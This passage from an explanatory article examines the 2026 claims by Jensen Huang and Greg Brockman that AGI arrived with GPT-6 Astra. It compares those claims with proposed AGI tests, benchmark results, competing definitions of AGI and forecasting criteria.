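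The range around the median is also wide. In the copy of uncertain date, a quarter of the probability is on dates before 23 September 2026, and another quarter is on dates after November 2029. Quoting only "September 2027" makes the forecast sound much more certain than it is.

### Announcements that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might one day look back on this period as when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

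The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which organises a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test. The proposals range from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test and Nils Nilsson's test of whether a system can do paid jobs.

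Nobody had evaluated Astra on some of these tests. The society's entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, cite evidence from earlier GPT models. The best independent evidence on unfamiliar tasks came from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages aren't comparable with one another. Converting the 41.4% into one of Morris and colleagues' levels would also require knowing how skilled adults do on the same tasks.

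Within days of these statements, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with it. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. A company's systems may together do more than any one of them, but Brockman's remark was about a particular model.

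Huang and Brockman could both be right under a loose enough definition. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGIs because they could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues place that definition at their lowest general level, Emerging AGI. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived doesn't know which definition the speaker means, and Huang and Brockman both work for companies that benefit if customers and investors assume the more demanding one.

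Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, responded to Huang with a test he had designed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they agreed beforehand that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Both numbers are arbitrary, but they give supporters and critics of a model something definite to check.

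Brockman's remark, "I do think we're there," would not settle even the easier of Metaculus's questions. A credible statement from a developer is enough to settle that one, but the developer has to claim that an existing system meets the listed criteria, and Brockman's remark doesn't mention any of them.
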